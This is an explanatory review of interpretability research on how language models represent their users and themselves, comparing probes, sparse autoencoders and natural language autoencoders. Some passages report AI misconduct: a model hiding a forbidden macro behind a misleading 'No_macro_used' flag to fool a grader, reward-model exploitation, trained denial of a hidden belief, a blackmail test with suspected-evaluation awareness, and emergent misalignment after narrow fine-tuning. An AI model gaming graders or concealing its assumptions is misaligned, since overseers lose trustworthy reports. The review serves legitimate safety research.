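The test closest to reading a user attribute comes from Google DeepMind. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect whether a user was asking the chat version of Gemma 2 9B for something harmful. They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources.

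The test prompts were designed to be difficult. Some were harmful requests inside *jailbreaks*, wordings meant to get a model to comply, that did not appear in the training data. Others contained harmful text but asked for something harmless, such as synonyms for the text's key words, so a readout that only reacted to dangerous vocabulary would get them wrong.

The raw linear probe scored 0.999 on this shifted test set. The best single feature could not fit the training data. Combinations of about 20 features fit it and did well on new prompts from the same sources, but their accuracy dropped on the shifted set, while the raw probe's did not. The researchers had predicted the reverse. Training the dictionary further on chats closed only about half the gap.

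They also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction $\hat{x}$ instead of the activation $x$. This lowered the AUC by only 0.002 on prompts from the familiar sources but by 0.048 on the shifted set, where the probes ranked about one pair in 20 wrongly instead of one in 1,000. The reconstruction had lost information that made little difference on familiar prompts but mattered on new ones.

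Smith and colleagues suggest several explanations and suspect that more than one applies. The dictionary may lack the right features, or it may represent misleading cues just as well as the real signal. Harmful intent also may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts. In that case, the raw probe succeeds because it can construct a direction for any category people define, whether or not the model has a matching concept. The same could be true of "low socioeconomic status".

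These results, and similar ones elsewhere, led the team to give sparse autoencoder research a lower priority. The team did not call sparse autoencoders useless, and Google DeepMind later released the larger Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries.

### Choosing a feature by its name

People without labelled examples can still search the names of a dictionary's features for one that fits. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured how well this works. They tested 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in each of two Gemma 2 models. The concepts came from the generated names of Gemma Scope features, so every concept had a feature with a matching name. GPT-4o mini wrote texts that contained each concept, and the test set also included near misses that used a related word in another sense.

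The simplest of the supervised methods needs no training. It subtracts the average activation of the negative examples from that of the positive ones and uses the result as a direction:

$$v = \bar{x}_{+} - \bar{x}_{-}$$

| Readout | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 |
| A language model asked to rate the text | 0.929 |
| The best single feature, chosen with labels | 0.917 |
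| Word counts | 0.914 |
| The feature with the matching name | 0.695 |

The feature with the matching name ranks 30% of pairs wrongly, compared with 6% for the linear probe. Most of the gap comes from choosing the feature by name, because choosing with labeled examples can find one in the same dictionary that scores 0.917. Wu and colleagues attribute the problem partly to the names, which tend to describe particular words and miss more abstract concepts. Searching Neuronpedia for "teenager" and using the first result as a readout is an example of the weakest method in the table.

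The difference between the linear probe and the best single feature is harder to interpret because word counts already score 0.914, which leaves little room for either method to improve, as with TalkTuner's conversations. By Garg's formula with a ceiling of 1, the linear probe closes about 30% of the gap between the word-count score and the ceiling, and the best feature closes about 3%. The comparison also limits the autoencoder to a single feature.

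The ranking changes for steering, where the linear probe did worse than the SAE features, and both did far worse than prompting the model. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes the low ranking of sparse autoencoders for steering, but this dispute doesn't affect how well they read an attribute.

### When features come out ahead

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, got better results from features than from raw activations. They compared the two in three Gemma 2 models, on tasks such as detecting jailbreaks, harmful prompts and toxic messages in several languages. They summed each feature's strength over all tokens in a text, set the total to 1 if it exceeded 1 and to 0 otherwise, and gave the resulting values for all features to a logistic classifier.

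On toxic messages, this method had an F1 score of 0.85 to 0.90, against 0.80 to 0.85 for the raw probe. (The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a classifier misses cases or raises false alarms.) When the classifiers were transferred between languages, the full set of features reached the highest individual scores, but a small selection had a better average and varied less.

The raw probe in this study used activations from only the last token, while the features were totalled over the whole text. An insult at the start of a message counts directly towards the feature totals, but the raw probe can detect it only if the model has carried that information forward to the last token. The result may therefore show the benefit of reading more tokens.

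Kantamneni and colleagues tested this possibility on 60 of their datasets. They gave SAE probes the highest strength of each feature over all tokens, and built a raw probe that could also read the whole text. This *attention probe* learns two directions, $q$ and $v$, and computes

$$s = \sum_t a_t\,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{x_t \cdot q}}{\sum_j e^{x_j \cdot q}}$$

The direction $q$ determines how much each token counts, and $v$ reads the attribute from each token. SAE probes that used only the last token beat the raw probes on 2.2% of datasets. This rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes used all tokens, then fell to 8.7% when the raw probes did too. The forum post *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* reports that promising results for features repeatedly disappeared during the project once the researchers found a strong enough baseline.

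The objection applies less to Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025), which included attention probes. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, and its partner Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, later deployed the result, so both had an interest in its success. The task was to find names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to Rakuten's AI agent, in English and Japanese. To protect customers' privacy, the researchers trained the probes on synthetic messages and used real ones only for testing.

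They ran Llama 3.1 8B alongside the main model and trained probes on its raw activations and on the 32,768 features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The SAE probes found more of the personal data in real messages than the raw-activation probes or the attention probes did, and they lost less accuracy when moved from synthetic to real text. Their F1 score was 96%, compared with 51% when the same Llama model was asked to do the task.

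The baselines included random forests and XGBoost, whose decision trees split the data on one input at a time. This suits features better than raw activations, where a single number rarely has a clear meaning. But Goodfire also tried logistic regression and kept the best classifier for each kind of input, so the use of decision trees can't easily explain the whole difference.

A stronger baseline was DeBERTa, a much smaller language model that the researchers trained directly on the task. It matched the SAE probes at finding the exact boundaries of each item and beat them when partial matches counted. Goodfire argues for probes because new ones need almost no extra compute once a model's activations are available. This is a good reason to use probes, but it applies equally to probes on raw activations.

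SAE probes did not outperform raw probes on English-only data from the training distribution, though they were generally more robust when the researchers corrupted the labels. Goodfire suggests its results differ from earlier ones because of the Japanese text, the larger shift between training and test data, the classification of single tokens, or a dictionary with fewer features. The experiments did not show which of these mattered.

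| Study | Input to the SAE readout | Main rival on raw activations | More accurate of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kantamneni and colleagues | 16 or 128 features, mostly from the last token | Best of five classifiers, also attention probes | Raw |
| Smith and colleagues | 1 to 50 features | Linear probe | Raw |
| Wu and colleagues | 1 feature | Difference of means | Raw |
| Gallifant and colleagues | All features, all tokens | Linear probe on the last token only | SAE |
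| Goodfire | All features, token by token | XGBoost and attention probes | SAE |

### Acting on known concepts and discovering unknown ones

Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* that negative results like these come from using sparse autoencoders for the wrong task. Detecting harmful requests starts from an already specified concept. They argue that sparse autoencoders do better when the researcher is looking for unknown concepts. For example, one study looked for what makes people engage with a news headline. It selected the features that predicted engagement and had a language model name them. More of the resulting hypotheses were statistically significant than with other methods, and people rated them as more helpful.

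One of their explanations is that a reconstruction contains less information than the original activation. This alone doesn't show which probe should be more accurate, because researchers expected features to help by leaving out irrelevant information. However, Smith and colleagues' experiment with reconstructions showed that the lost information was relevant to harmful intent.

Their other argument is about how much harm errors do. If a feature leads researchers to suspect that headlines about protests attract readers, they can label headlines for protests and test the claim without the feature, so an unreliable feature does little harm. A dashboard has no such test, so an unreliable feature would give the user a wrong reading. This argument seems stronger to me than the one about information, and it suggests how to combine the methods. Someone who discovers a feature for users in distress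 can label conversations for distress and train a probe.

The division between known and unknown concepts is not strict. Goodfire's task started from known concepts, and features still beat the other probes. *Position* acknowledges a growing number of such results and allows that better autoencoders may compete on known concepts too.

A method's usefulness for discovery should also be tested against baselines. While preparing their data, Smith and colleagues noticed that a sparse autoencoder feature for question marks separated harmless prompts from harmful ones, because only the harmless collection contained questions. They removed this and similar cues before training, which probably helped the raw probe as well. They doubted they would have noticed the problem with raw probes alone.

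Kantamneni and colleagues found something similar in a collection of texts by people and by ChatGPT. A feature active on full stops distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.82, because the ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop. But they also found punctuation when they ran the ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of the Pile and looked at where it scored highest. The dictionary's remaining advantage is that it can separate several cues into different features, whereas a probe combines them into one score.

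### How far this applies to users

None of these five studies compares the methods on a user attribute such as age or education. Harmful intent is the closest attribute they test, but it describes a single request. Some of the 113 tasks concern personal attributes, such as a historical figure's gender, but these attributes belong to people named in the text, so the tasks do not test whether a readout links an attribute to the user.

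Evidence about a user may also be spread over a long conversation. Smith and colleagues could read harmful intent about as well from the token that closes the user's message as from all tokens, which suggests that the model gathers the information at that token. If it does the same with the user's age, the advantage of raw probes should carry over. If the evidence stays spread out, a comparison would have to give both methods the whole conversation.

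As in Goodfire's experiment, probes for user attributes are usually trained on synthetic data and then have to work on real users. The Transluce decoder identified the gender of only 61% of real users. Features might make the transition from synthetic to real data easier, as they did for personal data. But this advantage might not extend to gender, because a real user may give hardly any sign of it, whereas a phone number looks much the same in synthetic and real messages.

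All five studies also score a readout against the text's label, not against the value of the attribute that the model uses when it answers. Where raw probes were more accurate, part of their advantage may therefore come from information that the model doesn't use. A single feature might match the value the model uses more closely, or it might just be less accurate, and these experiments can't distinguish the two.

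Huang and colleagues come closest to comparing the two methods on user attributes. Their restricted decoder uses 16 active concepts per token, which were about as informative about gender and age as the full activations. They trained these concepts together with the decoder, whereas an ordinary sparse autoencoder is trained to reconstruct activations. A few active concepts can therefore hold enough information about the user, at least when the training rewards keeping it.

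## Can a dictionary reveal something about the user that nobody had thought to label, and what does it miss?

Probes detect only the attributes that researchers train them to detect. When answering a medical question, the model may treat the user as an expert, as distrustful of doctors, as distressed, or as likely to act on the answer without checking it. Any of these could change the answer more than the user's gender does, and none is among TalkTuner's four attributes. A dictionary might reveal such a variable even if nobody had thought to label it.

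None of the dictionary studies discussed here demonstrates a feature for the user's expertise, trust or distress, or for whether the user will check the answer. This is only weak evidence that such features don't exist, because most of the studies were designed to find something else. The closest direct test concerns gender, which the researchers had planted.

### A hidden assumption about gender

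Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained one copy of the chatbot Gemma 2 9B to treat every user as a woman and another to treat every user as a man. For example, when a user asked how much iron they needed each day, the first copy was trained to answer 18 mg and the second 8 mg. They also trained both copies to deny knowing the user's gender. They mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat because, in an earlier draft, the narrow training had biased the activations towards the secret.

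A smaller model, Gemma 3 4B, then had to guess the user's gender from a single question and answer. Gender rarely mattered to the questions, which were about things like posture at a desk, so the guesser was right only about half the time. The researchers next gave it a readout of the activations at words such as "I" and "my" in the user's question. For the dictionary readout, they took a published Gemma Scope dictionary and scored each feature by

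$$\text{score}(i) = \bar{f}_i \cdot \log\frac{1}{d_i}$$

Here $\bar{f}_i$ is the feature's average strength at the chosen words, and $d_i$ is the share of tokens in ordinary text on which it is active. The second factor lowers the scores of features that are active on almost every token. A feature with a strength of 2 that is active on one token in ten scores 4.6, while a feature with a strength of 1 that is active on one token in 10,000 scores 9.2. The guesser received the generated names of the 200 highest-scoring features.

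Three other readouts gave lists of tokens to the guesser. One, the *logit lens*, treats the middle-layer activation as if it came from the last layer and lists the tokens that would then be most probable. Another lists the tokens whose vectors are most similar to the activation, and the third lists those most similar to the top features' directions.

| Readout given to the guesser | Correct on ordinary questions | Correct when users ask for their gender | Correct on ordinary questions, readout from the original model |
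|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 50% | 52% |
| Names of the top features | 85% | 87% | 50% |
| Tokens similar to the top features | 58% | 61% | 42% |
| Logit lens | 68% | 66% | 52% |
| Tokens similar to the activation | 56% | 58% | 49% |

The feature names were by far the most useful readout. Names from the original model, which had no secret, didn't help, so the useful ones must reflect what the extra training added. With the text alone, the guesser did no better than chance, so the wording can't explain the result, though it could explain TalkTuner's accuracies. The result also shows that a dictionary can expose an assumption even when the model generates text denying it.

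The experiment doesn't show that a dictionary would reveal an assumption nobody suspected. The researchers told the guesser that the model knew the user's gender and gave it two answers to choose from. Someone reading the 200 names without that hint might not have picked out gender. Training had also fixed the secret, so it was the same in every conversation. In ordinary use, a model has to estimate gender from weak evidence, and the signal in the activations may be weaker.

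### Differences nobody had specified

Comparing two models is a more open-ended search, because the researchers don't have to say what the difference will be. Earlier comparisons applied one model's dictionary to another version of it. A *crosscoder* instead learns one dictionary for the base and chat versions together. Each feature has a single strength $f_i$ but two directions, one for each version:

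$$\hat{x}^{\text{base}} = \sum_i f_i\, d_i^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{x}^{\text{chat}} = \sum_i f_i\, d_i^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

If $d_i^{\text{base}}$ shrinks to almost nothing while $d_i^{\text{chat}}$ doesn't, the feature seems to belong to the chat version alone. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that the usual L1 penalty makes some shared features look chat-specific, and that a top-k rule largely avoids this. They then found chat-specific features in Gemma 2 2B, including ones for false information, personal questions and several kinds of request that the model refuses.

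Nobody had specified these features in advance, so they count as discoveries. But they concern what the user asks and how the model should respond, and a model can detect a personal question without estimating anything about the person asking.

In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) compare sets of texts in a similar way. They run each text through Llama 3.3 70B, record the highest strength each of 65,536 features reaches, and count how many texts in each set activate each feature. The features with the largest differences in frequency suggest how the sets differ. On 1,000 chat prompts, this showed that Grok-4, a model from xAI, clarified ambiguities 20 percentage points more often than nine other models. For example, when a riddle about eggs in a carton ended with a question about a basket, Grok-4 pointed out the mismatch.

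This seems to be a real surprise, although the researchers made some choices in finding it. They renamed the 200 features that differed most, asked a language model for the "most significant, interesting differences", and had another model check the proposals against every response. The method used far fewer tokens than having language models compare the texts directly (3.5 million against more than 25 million when comparing several models).

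In the same study, the researchers also hid ten unusual texts, such as Croatian ones full of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. They then searched the dictionary for pairs of features that occurred together unexpectedly often, and this recovered the planted combinations. A language model given all the texts found the combinations only when the texts were shuffled into certain orders.

Llama's features here describe text that other models wrote, so they don't show what those models represented about their users. But the method could be adapted to look for user variables. Researchers could take medical conversations in which a model did or didn't advise seeing a doctor, and compare which of that model's own features were active on the users' messages in each group. A feature that differed would be a candidate for something the model represented about the user, even if nobody had named it. Jiang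 and colleagues don't test this.

### Why a feature may be missing

Kissane and colleagues suspected that training neglects concepts that are rare in its text, and a small calculation shows why. Suppose a feature is active on a share $p$ of tokens and lowers the squared error by $\delta$ each time, at a penalty of $\lambda$. Its average saving per token is

$$p\,(\delta - \lambda)$$

With $\delta = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, a feature active on one token in 100 lowers the loss by 0.004, and one active on one token in a million lowers it by 0.0000004. The second feature may matter much more to a user, but the loss doesn't account for that.

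*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect in large dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, now an old model. A concept usually got its own feature only if it occurred in the training text at least about once per $N$ tokens, where $N$ is the number of active features. By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion active features. The largest dictionary in the study had 34 million features, many of them never active, and it had features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although the model could list them all.

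The frequency of a user variable depends on how many tokens the model represents it on. Suppose one user in 100 is distressed, and the model represents this on only five tokens of a 1,000-token conversation. The feature would be active on one token in 20,000, so a dictionary with 16,000 working features might or might not have it, while a dictionary with a million probably would. If the model represented the distress on every token, the feature would be active on one token in 100.

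The clearest example of a missing feature comes from a model that researchers had trained to exploit the biases of reward models, which score answers during training. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) had an automated investigator look for the reason behind this model's odd habits. With a dictionary trained on generic text, the investigator found features for single habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that these habits all exploit known biases. An earlier dictionary, whose training text included the documents that had taught the model about these biases, did have a feature for that idea at the same layer. The generic dictionary therefore missed information that the activations contained.

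A dictionary could easily lack a single feature for a user variable. It might have features for questions about dosage, medical abbreviations and a clinical tone, but none for "the user is a doctor". Even if a broad feature exists, it can stay inactive in cases that a narrower feature covers, a problem known as feature absorption.

A user variable may also lie in the part of the activation that the dictionary leaves unexplained. A dictionary that explains 95% of the variance can completely miss a user variable that accounts for 1%.

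Jiang and colleagues found descriptions for 61,521 of the 65,536 features in Goodfire's dictionary, and they suggest that the rest may be missing because Goodfire removed many harmful features. If so, a search of this dictionary may miss features that represent users who plan to harm themselves or others.

### A short list of concepts and a decoder to read it

The predictive concept decoder of Huang and colleagues combines a dictionary with the question-answering decoders trained on Transluce's SynthSys data. An encoder turns each activation $a$ into a short list of active concepts, and a second language model receives only

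$$a' = W_{\text{emb}}\,\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b_{\text{enc}})$$

and answers questions about it in words. TopK is the top-k rule, here with 16 concepts per token. The encoder never sees the question, so it can't tailor its list to what someone wants to know, and a person can read the list without asking anything. This makes some discovery possible, while the decoder still answers questions about a chosen attribute, as a probe does.

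The encoder and decoder are first trained together on web text. Each passage is split into three pieces of 16 tokens. The model under study reads the first two, the encoder compresses the activations from the middle piece, and the decoder has to predict the last piece from the active concepts. The concepts are therefore trained to help predict the text that follows rather than reconstruct the current activation. Without further changes, nearly a third of the concepts became inactive during a run of 72 million tokens. Adding a loss term that pulls inactive concepts towards current activations kept over 90% of them in use.

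The researchers then froze the encoder and trained the decoder to answer questions about users. The decoder needed a first stage of 36 million tokens to match, on gender and age, a decoder that reads the full activations. It did poorly when they replaced the encoder with their best ordinary sparse autoencoder, so features that are good for rebuilding activations don't necessarily keep what the model represents about its user.

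Ordinary sparse autoencoders did better in other respects. For each SynthSys attribute, Huang and colleagues measured how well the best single concept separated two of the attribute's values, such as married and divorced. They also measured how well each concept's generated name predicted when it would be active. Sparse autoencoders with 50 active features overtook the new encoder past 36 million training tokens, when the new encoder's results were levelling off.

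In a further test, Huang and colleagues added directions for 58 concepts, such as oceans and denim, to the activations. Both dictionaries reliably listed at least one related concept, but the sparse autoencoder listed more direct matches. The researchers conclude that standard sparse autoencoders may still be the best dictionaries for studying a model's activations. The predictive concepts seem more useful to a decoder that answers questions about users than to a person reading the list.

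In one example, a hidden instruction implies that the user is male, and the user asks about warning signs of hormonal imbalances. Two of the relevant active concepts are labeled as being about the token "Jeff" and the name "Luis". The decoder can learn that these indicate a man, but a person reading the list might conclude that someone called Luis was mentioned in the conversation.

The list of 16 concepts can also leave out things the model represents. In one test, the decoder had to report that a disguised request would lead the model to give dangerous instructions. For one type of disguise, removing the 16-concept limit more than tripled the decoder's success rate, even though it had never been trained without the limit. The activations contained the information, but it was not among the 16 strongest concepts.

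The decoder is a language model and can invent an answer that fits the question. Huang and colleagues asked it whether the model was more concerned about the user or itself when refusing 50 harmful requests, and it mentioned legal liability about half the time. This is surprising because the model usually cites the user's safety, but the question had already introduced the idea of self-interest. As support, they report that a concept for legal contexts was active in 48 of the 50 cases. However, the concept's name also covers full stops and references to future events, so it might be active on almost any sentence. Its activity on harmless requests would be a useful comparison.

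### Describing an activation in words

A *natural language autoencoder* needs neither a question nor a fixed list of concepts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build it from two copies of the model under study. The first, the *verbalizer*, receives a single activation $h$ and writes a description $z$ of a few paragraphs. The second, the *reconstructor*, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average error

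$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2$$

where $R(z)$ is the rebuilt activation. The share of variance explained is

$$1 - \frac{L}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. The finished versions reach 0.6 to 0.8, so 20% to 40% of the variance is missing from what the descriptions convey.

This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. The researchers therefore first train the verbalizer on summaries from Claude Opus 4.5, which had to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at the end of a piece of text. They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. Although nobody labels users, Claude's summaries influence what kinds of things the descriptions mention. If the summaries rarely mention trust, for example, the verbalizer may be less likely to mention it.

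This method produced the best example so far of an unexpected finding about a user. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in another language to messages written entirely in English. In one such case, the descriptions repeatedly suggested that the user's first language was "really" Russian. The user had mentioned vodka, but the references to Russian began before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian after the researchers replaced it with "champagne".

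In five conversations that each switched to a different language, the descriptions mentioned the coming language well before the switch and hardly mentioned any other foreign language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then suspected that some training prompts had been translated into English while their answers were left in the original language, and they found such examples. They say they can hardly imagine a question for a supervised method that would have led them to this fault.

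I think this counts as a discovery, with two reservations. The odd replies had already drawn attention to language, so the researchers knew roughly where to look. Also, counting the names of languages in the descriptions can't distinguish an estimate of the user from a plan to reply in Russian. The faulty data would teach a model to guess the original language of a prompt, which it could do without representing a person. The descriptions that refer explicitly to the user suggest that the model is estimating the user, but they come from a verbalizer whose output is sometimes fabricated.

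The descriptions also nearly capture one of the variables from the start of this section, whether the user will check the answer. Claude Mythos Preview was told during training not to use macros in a script, but it used one and added a variable called "No_macro_used" with the value "True". The descriptions mentioned a grader whom this variable might mislead, although the model wrote nothing about this. The model seems to have represented someone who would check its work, even if not an ordinary user.

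In safety tests, the descriptions sometimes suggest something close to distrust, with the model suspecting that the scenario is artificial and there may be no real user. In one test, where the model could blackmail an engineer, a description included the phrase "designed to manipulate me" about the scenario. The researchers searched for such suspicions at 50 random tokens per reply. They found them in more than 5% of replies on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never voiced a suspicion. They also found them in 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. Because the researchers had decided in advance what to look for, this is closer to probing than to discovery.

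Two of the paper's checks help show that the descriptions are more than plausible stories. When the researchers made test prompts more realistic, the descriptions tended to mention testing less often. In the other check, the researchers told the model in a system prompt that even numbers would be rewarded, and it gave even numbers although the user had asked for an odd one. They then edited the description to say that even numbers were penalised, rebuilt the activation from each version, and steered the model with the difference. The model gave odd numbers more often, and the increase was larger than with random directions.

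### What the descriptions invent and omit

The descriptions often contain false claims about the text, and more training doesn't make these less frequent. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that doesn't appear in the passage. Claims about the general theme are more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recur over several tokens are more likely to be true. This suggests giving some weight to a repeated claim that the user is worried about their health, but very little to a single claim that they are a nurse from Leeds.

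Anyone can check a claim about the text by reading it, but there is no such reference for a claim about what the model assumes, and the verbalizer could infer more than the activation contains. If the activation represents only a dress, the verbalizer may write that the user is a woman. Reconstruction might not penalise this much, because the reconstructor is a copy of the same model and could turn "woman" back into something close to "dress". The stereotypes of role-played training data could therefore return even without labels. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the general risk of such inferences, though not this example. A sparse autoencoder or linear probe is less able to add such inferences, because it applies only simple operations to the activation.

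A description may also leave out something the activation contains. It has room for fewer than 500 tokens, and training rewards mentioning whatever most helps reconstruction, which may not include the user. What the descriptions mention also depends on the layer. In the model that exploited reward models, an autoencoder trained just before the middle layer described the underlying idea, while one trained two-thirds of the way through mentioned specific habits but not that idea. The model may therefore still represent a variable that the descriptions don't mention, just as it may represent one that has no dictionary feature.

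Anthropic has released training code for natural language autoencoders and several trained versions. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, describe the ones on Neuronpedia, for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, and warn that they can produce incorrect explanations. Outside researchers can use these to look for user variables in open models, but large searches are slow. Neuronpedia's default limit is 120 requests an hour, each for up to 16 tokens, or 1,920 tokens an hour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical, even with the model on their own hardware, to describe every token of a conversation longer than about 10,000 tokens, whereas a probe or a sparse autoencoder could process them all.

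## What has each method found about the model's representation of itself?

Researchers can learn a user's true age from a survey, but they have no comparable way to get the truth about a language model. The model will answer questions about itself, but its training shapes those answers. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 how it felt about possibly being withdrawn from service by the company. Before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, the model wrote that it had no strong sense of self-preservation. Afterwards it wrote that, if it had anything like continuous experience, there was "something unsettling about obsolescence". Post-training may have changed the model's state or only how it describes itself, and the answers alone aren't enough to tell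 which.

Researchers therefore take their labels from elsewhere. Most often they instruct the model to play a role, such as a sarcastic assistant, and label its activations with that role. A readout trained this way may detect the instruction as much as the character. Researchers also label activations by behaviour, for example by having a second model judge whether a reply is malicious, but these labels miss anything that doesn't show in the reply. Both methods depend on a theory of what there is to measure. For example, *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), an audit of open models, covers 53 traits, including 17 for clinical work, 8 for elementary education and the Big Five, psychology's standard dimensions of personality. The researchers described the high and low end of each trait themselves.

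### From a trait description to a direction

A *persona vector* is a direction for one character trait, such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Runjin Chen's team at Anthropic introduced the method in 2025. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, it starts from nothing more than a plain-language description of the trait, and the rest is automatic. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) goes through the steps for altruism:

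1. The researchers describe the trait, here as responses that benefit other people, often at a cost to the speaker.
2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes 50 moral dilemmas about matters such as charitable giving and helping coworkers.
3. The model under study answers each dilemma after five different instructions to be altruistic and five to be the opposite, which makes 500 combinations.
4. The researchers take the difference between the two groups' average activations.

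Like a persona vector, the most accurate readout in Wu and colleagues' comparison was a difference of means, but it came from texts that another model had written about a concept. A persona vector comes from the model's own replies, so it is more likely to describe how the model is behaving. The same steps work for more than traits, and *Persona Vectors in Games* also uses them to build a direction for what the model expects of other players.

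To monitor a conversation, researchers score new activations along the persona vector and watch whether the score rises. *Neural Transparency* (2025), which put such scores into an interface for users, tested whether they measure degrees of a trait. A language model wrote system prompts that expressed each trait more or less strongly, and the scores rose roughly in line with the intended strength. But the prompts described the trait being scored, so a classifier given only the prompt might have done as well. For some traits the model also refused to answer more often, which left fewer examples and may have made those vectors less faithful. Refusals are presumably most common for harmful traits, which are the most important ones to monitor.

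### One main direction among 275 characters

A harder test is whether a score predicts behaviour that the prompt doesn't describe. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) tried this with a method between probes and dictionaries. With help from Claude Sonnet 4, the researchers listed 275 roles, such as *consultant* and *leviathan*, and wrote five system prompts for each. They combined each prompt with 240 questions, such as how the model views people who take credit for others' work, to get 1,200 replies per role from each of three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). A judge model picked out the replies that played the role, and the researchers averaged the activations over these to get the *role vector*.

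Up to this point, the labels come from instructed role-play, as they do for persona vectors. The researchers chose the roles, but they then ran *principal component analysis* on the role vectors without using the labels. This method computes from the vectors the direction along which they vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on.

The first direction ran from bards, ghosts and leviathans at one end to evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. Roles had nearly the same positions along it in all three models, with correlations above 0.92, while the later directions differed more. Lu and colleagues then measured where the model's ordinary replies, which had not been used to calculate the directions, fell along each one. On a scale where the role vectors run from 0 to 1, these replies lay 0.03 from one end of the first direction, and between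 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end of each of the next nine. So these characters seem to differ mainly in how much they resemble the default Assistant.

For their other experiments, the researchers computed the direction from the contrast itself and named it the *Assistant Axis*:

$$v = \bar{x}_{\text{default}} - \bar{x}_{\text{roles}}$$

This result may partly reflect the choice of roles, since a list with many office jobs and many supernatural beings would tend to produce an axis between them. The analysis also included separate vectors for replies in which the model partly played a role while still identifying itself as an AI, which builds some contrast with the Assistant into the data. A rerun with 240 traits instead of roles gives the result some support, because it produced a similar main direction, from flippant and bitter to methodical and calm.

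The axis also affects behaviour. When the researchers told Qwen to be an economist and asked where it came from, it named its developer. When they steered it away from the Assistant, it wrote that it was born in São Paulo. Jailbreaks that assign the model a harmful persona succeeded between 65% and 89% of the time, and steering towards the Assistant lowered this rate. A gentler intervention, *activation capping*, changes the activation $h$ only when its score falls below a floor $\tau$:

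$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(v \cdot h - \tau,\ 0)$$

If $v$ has length 1, the floor is 3 and the score is 1, capping adds $2v$, which raises the score to 3. If the score is already 5, capping does nothing. In Qwen and Llama, capping cut harmful replies to these jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering results on four tests of ability. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the floor using results from these same tests, so capping may work less well elsewhere.

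They then used the axis to monitor conversations of up to 15 turns in which another language model played the user. The model stayed close to the Assistant during coding and writing tasks. All three models drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. However, a numerical summary of the user's latest message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis. Much of the reading can therefore be predicted from the user's words, without access to the activations of the model under study. The reading may still be correct, because the user's words may be what moves the model out of character, but the activations can add less information beyond those words.

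To test behaviour, the researchers gave the model a role in the first turn and asked for something harmful in the second. The model's position on the axis in the first turn had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful replies in the second, accounting for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. Replies were very rarely harmful when the model was near the Assistant end of the axis. Further away, the rate of harmful replies depended on the character. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful replies.

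### Features that nobody had asked for

Researchers can also start from a dictionary by asking the model about itself and seeing which features become active. Anthropic's researchers did this in 2024 with the large dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, removing the features that were also active on a similarly worded question about the weather. The remaining features included ones for robots, destructive AI, consciousness, moral agency, entrapment and ghosts. This method can therefore find features for concepts, such as ghosts, that few researchers would have thought to probe for.

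They also found a feature for dialogue and assistants that was active in almost any chat. When they set it to minus two times its usual maximum, the model stopped answering as an assistant and wrote more like a person. They urged caution in interpreting the other features. For example, a feature for emotions may be active because the model is about to write that it has none.

OpenAI's study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* linked features to a change in the model's character. Training GPT-4o on bad advice in a single field can make it malicious in general, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. After training on incorrect car maintenance advice, the model suggested ideas such as robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. The training data contained nothing like this, so the researchers looked for what had changed inside the model.

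The researchers ran GPT-4o on 44 prompts before and after such training and ranked the dictionary's features by how much their average activity had increased. They steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 features and kept the ten that made it most malicious without making more than 10% of its replies incoherent. Steering against these ten made the models that had undergone the training behave better. The strongest of the ten features is most active on the speech of morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that ask the model to adopt a persona. When the researchers steered GPT-4o with this *toxic persona* feature, it answered in the style of a comically evil character. Several of the other nine features relate to sarcasm.

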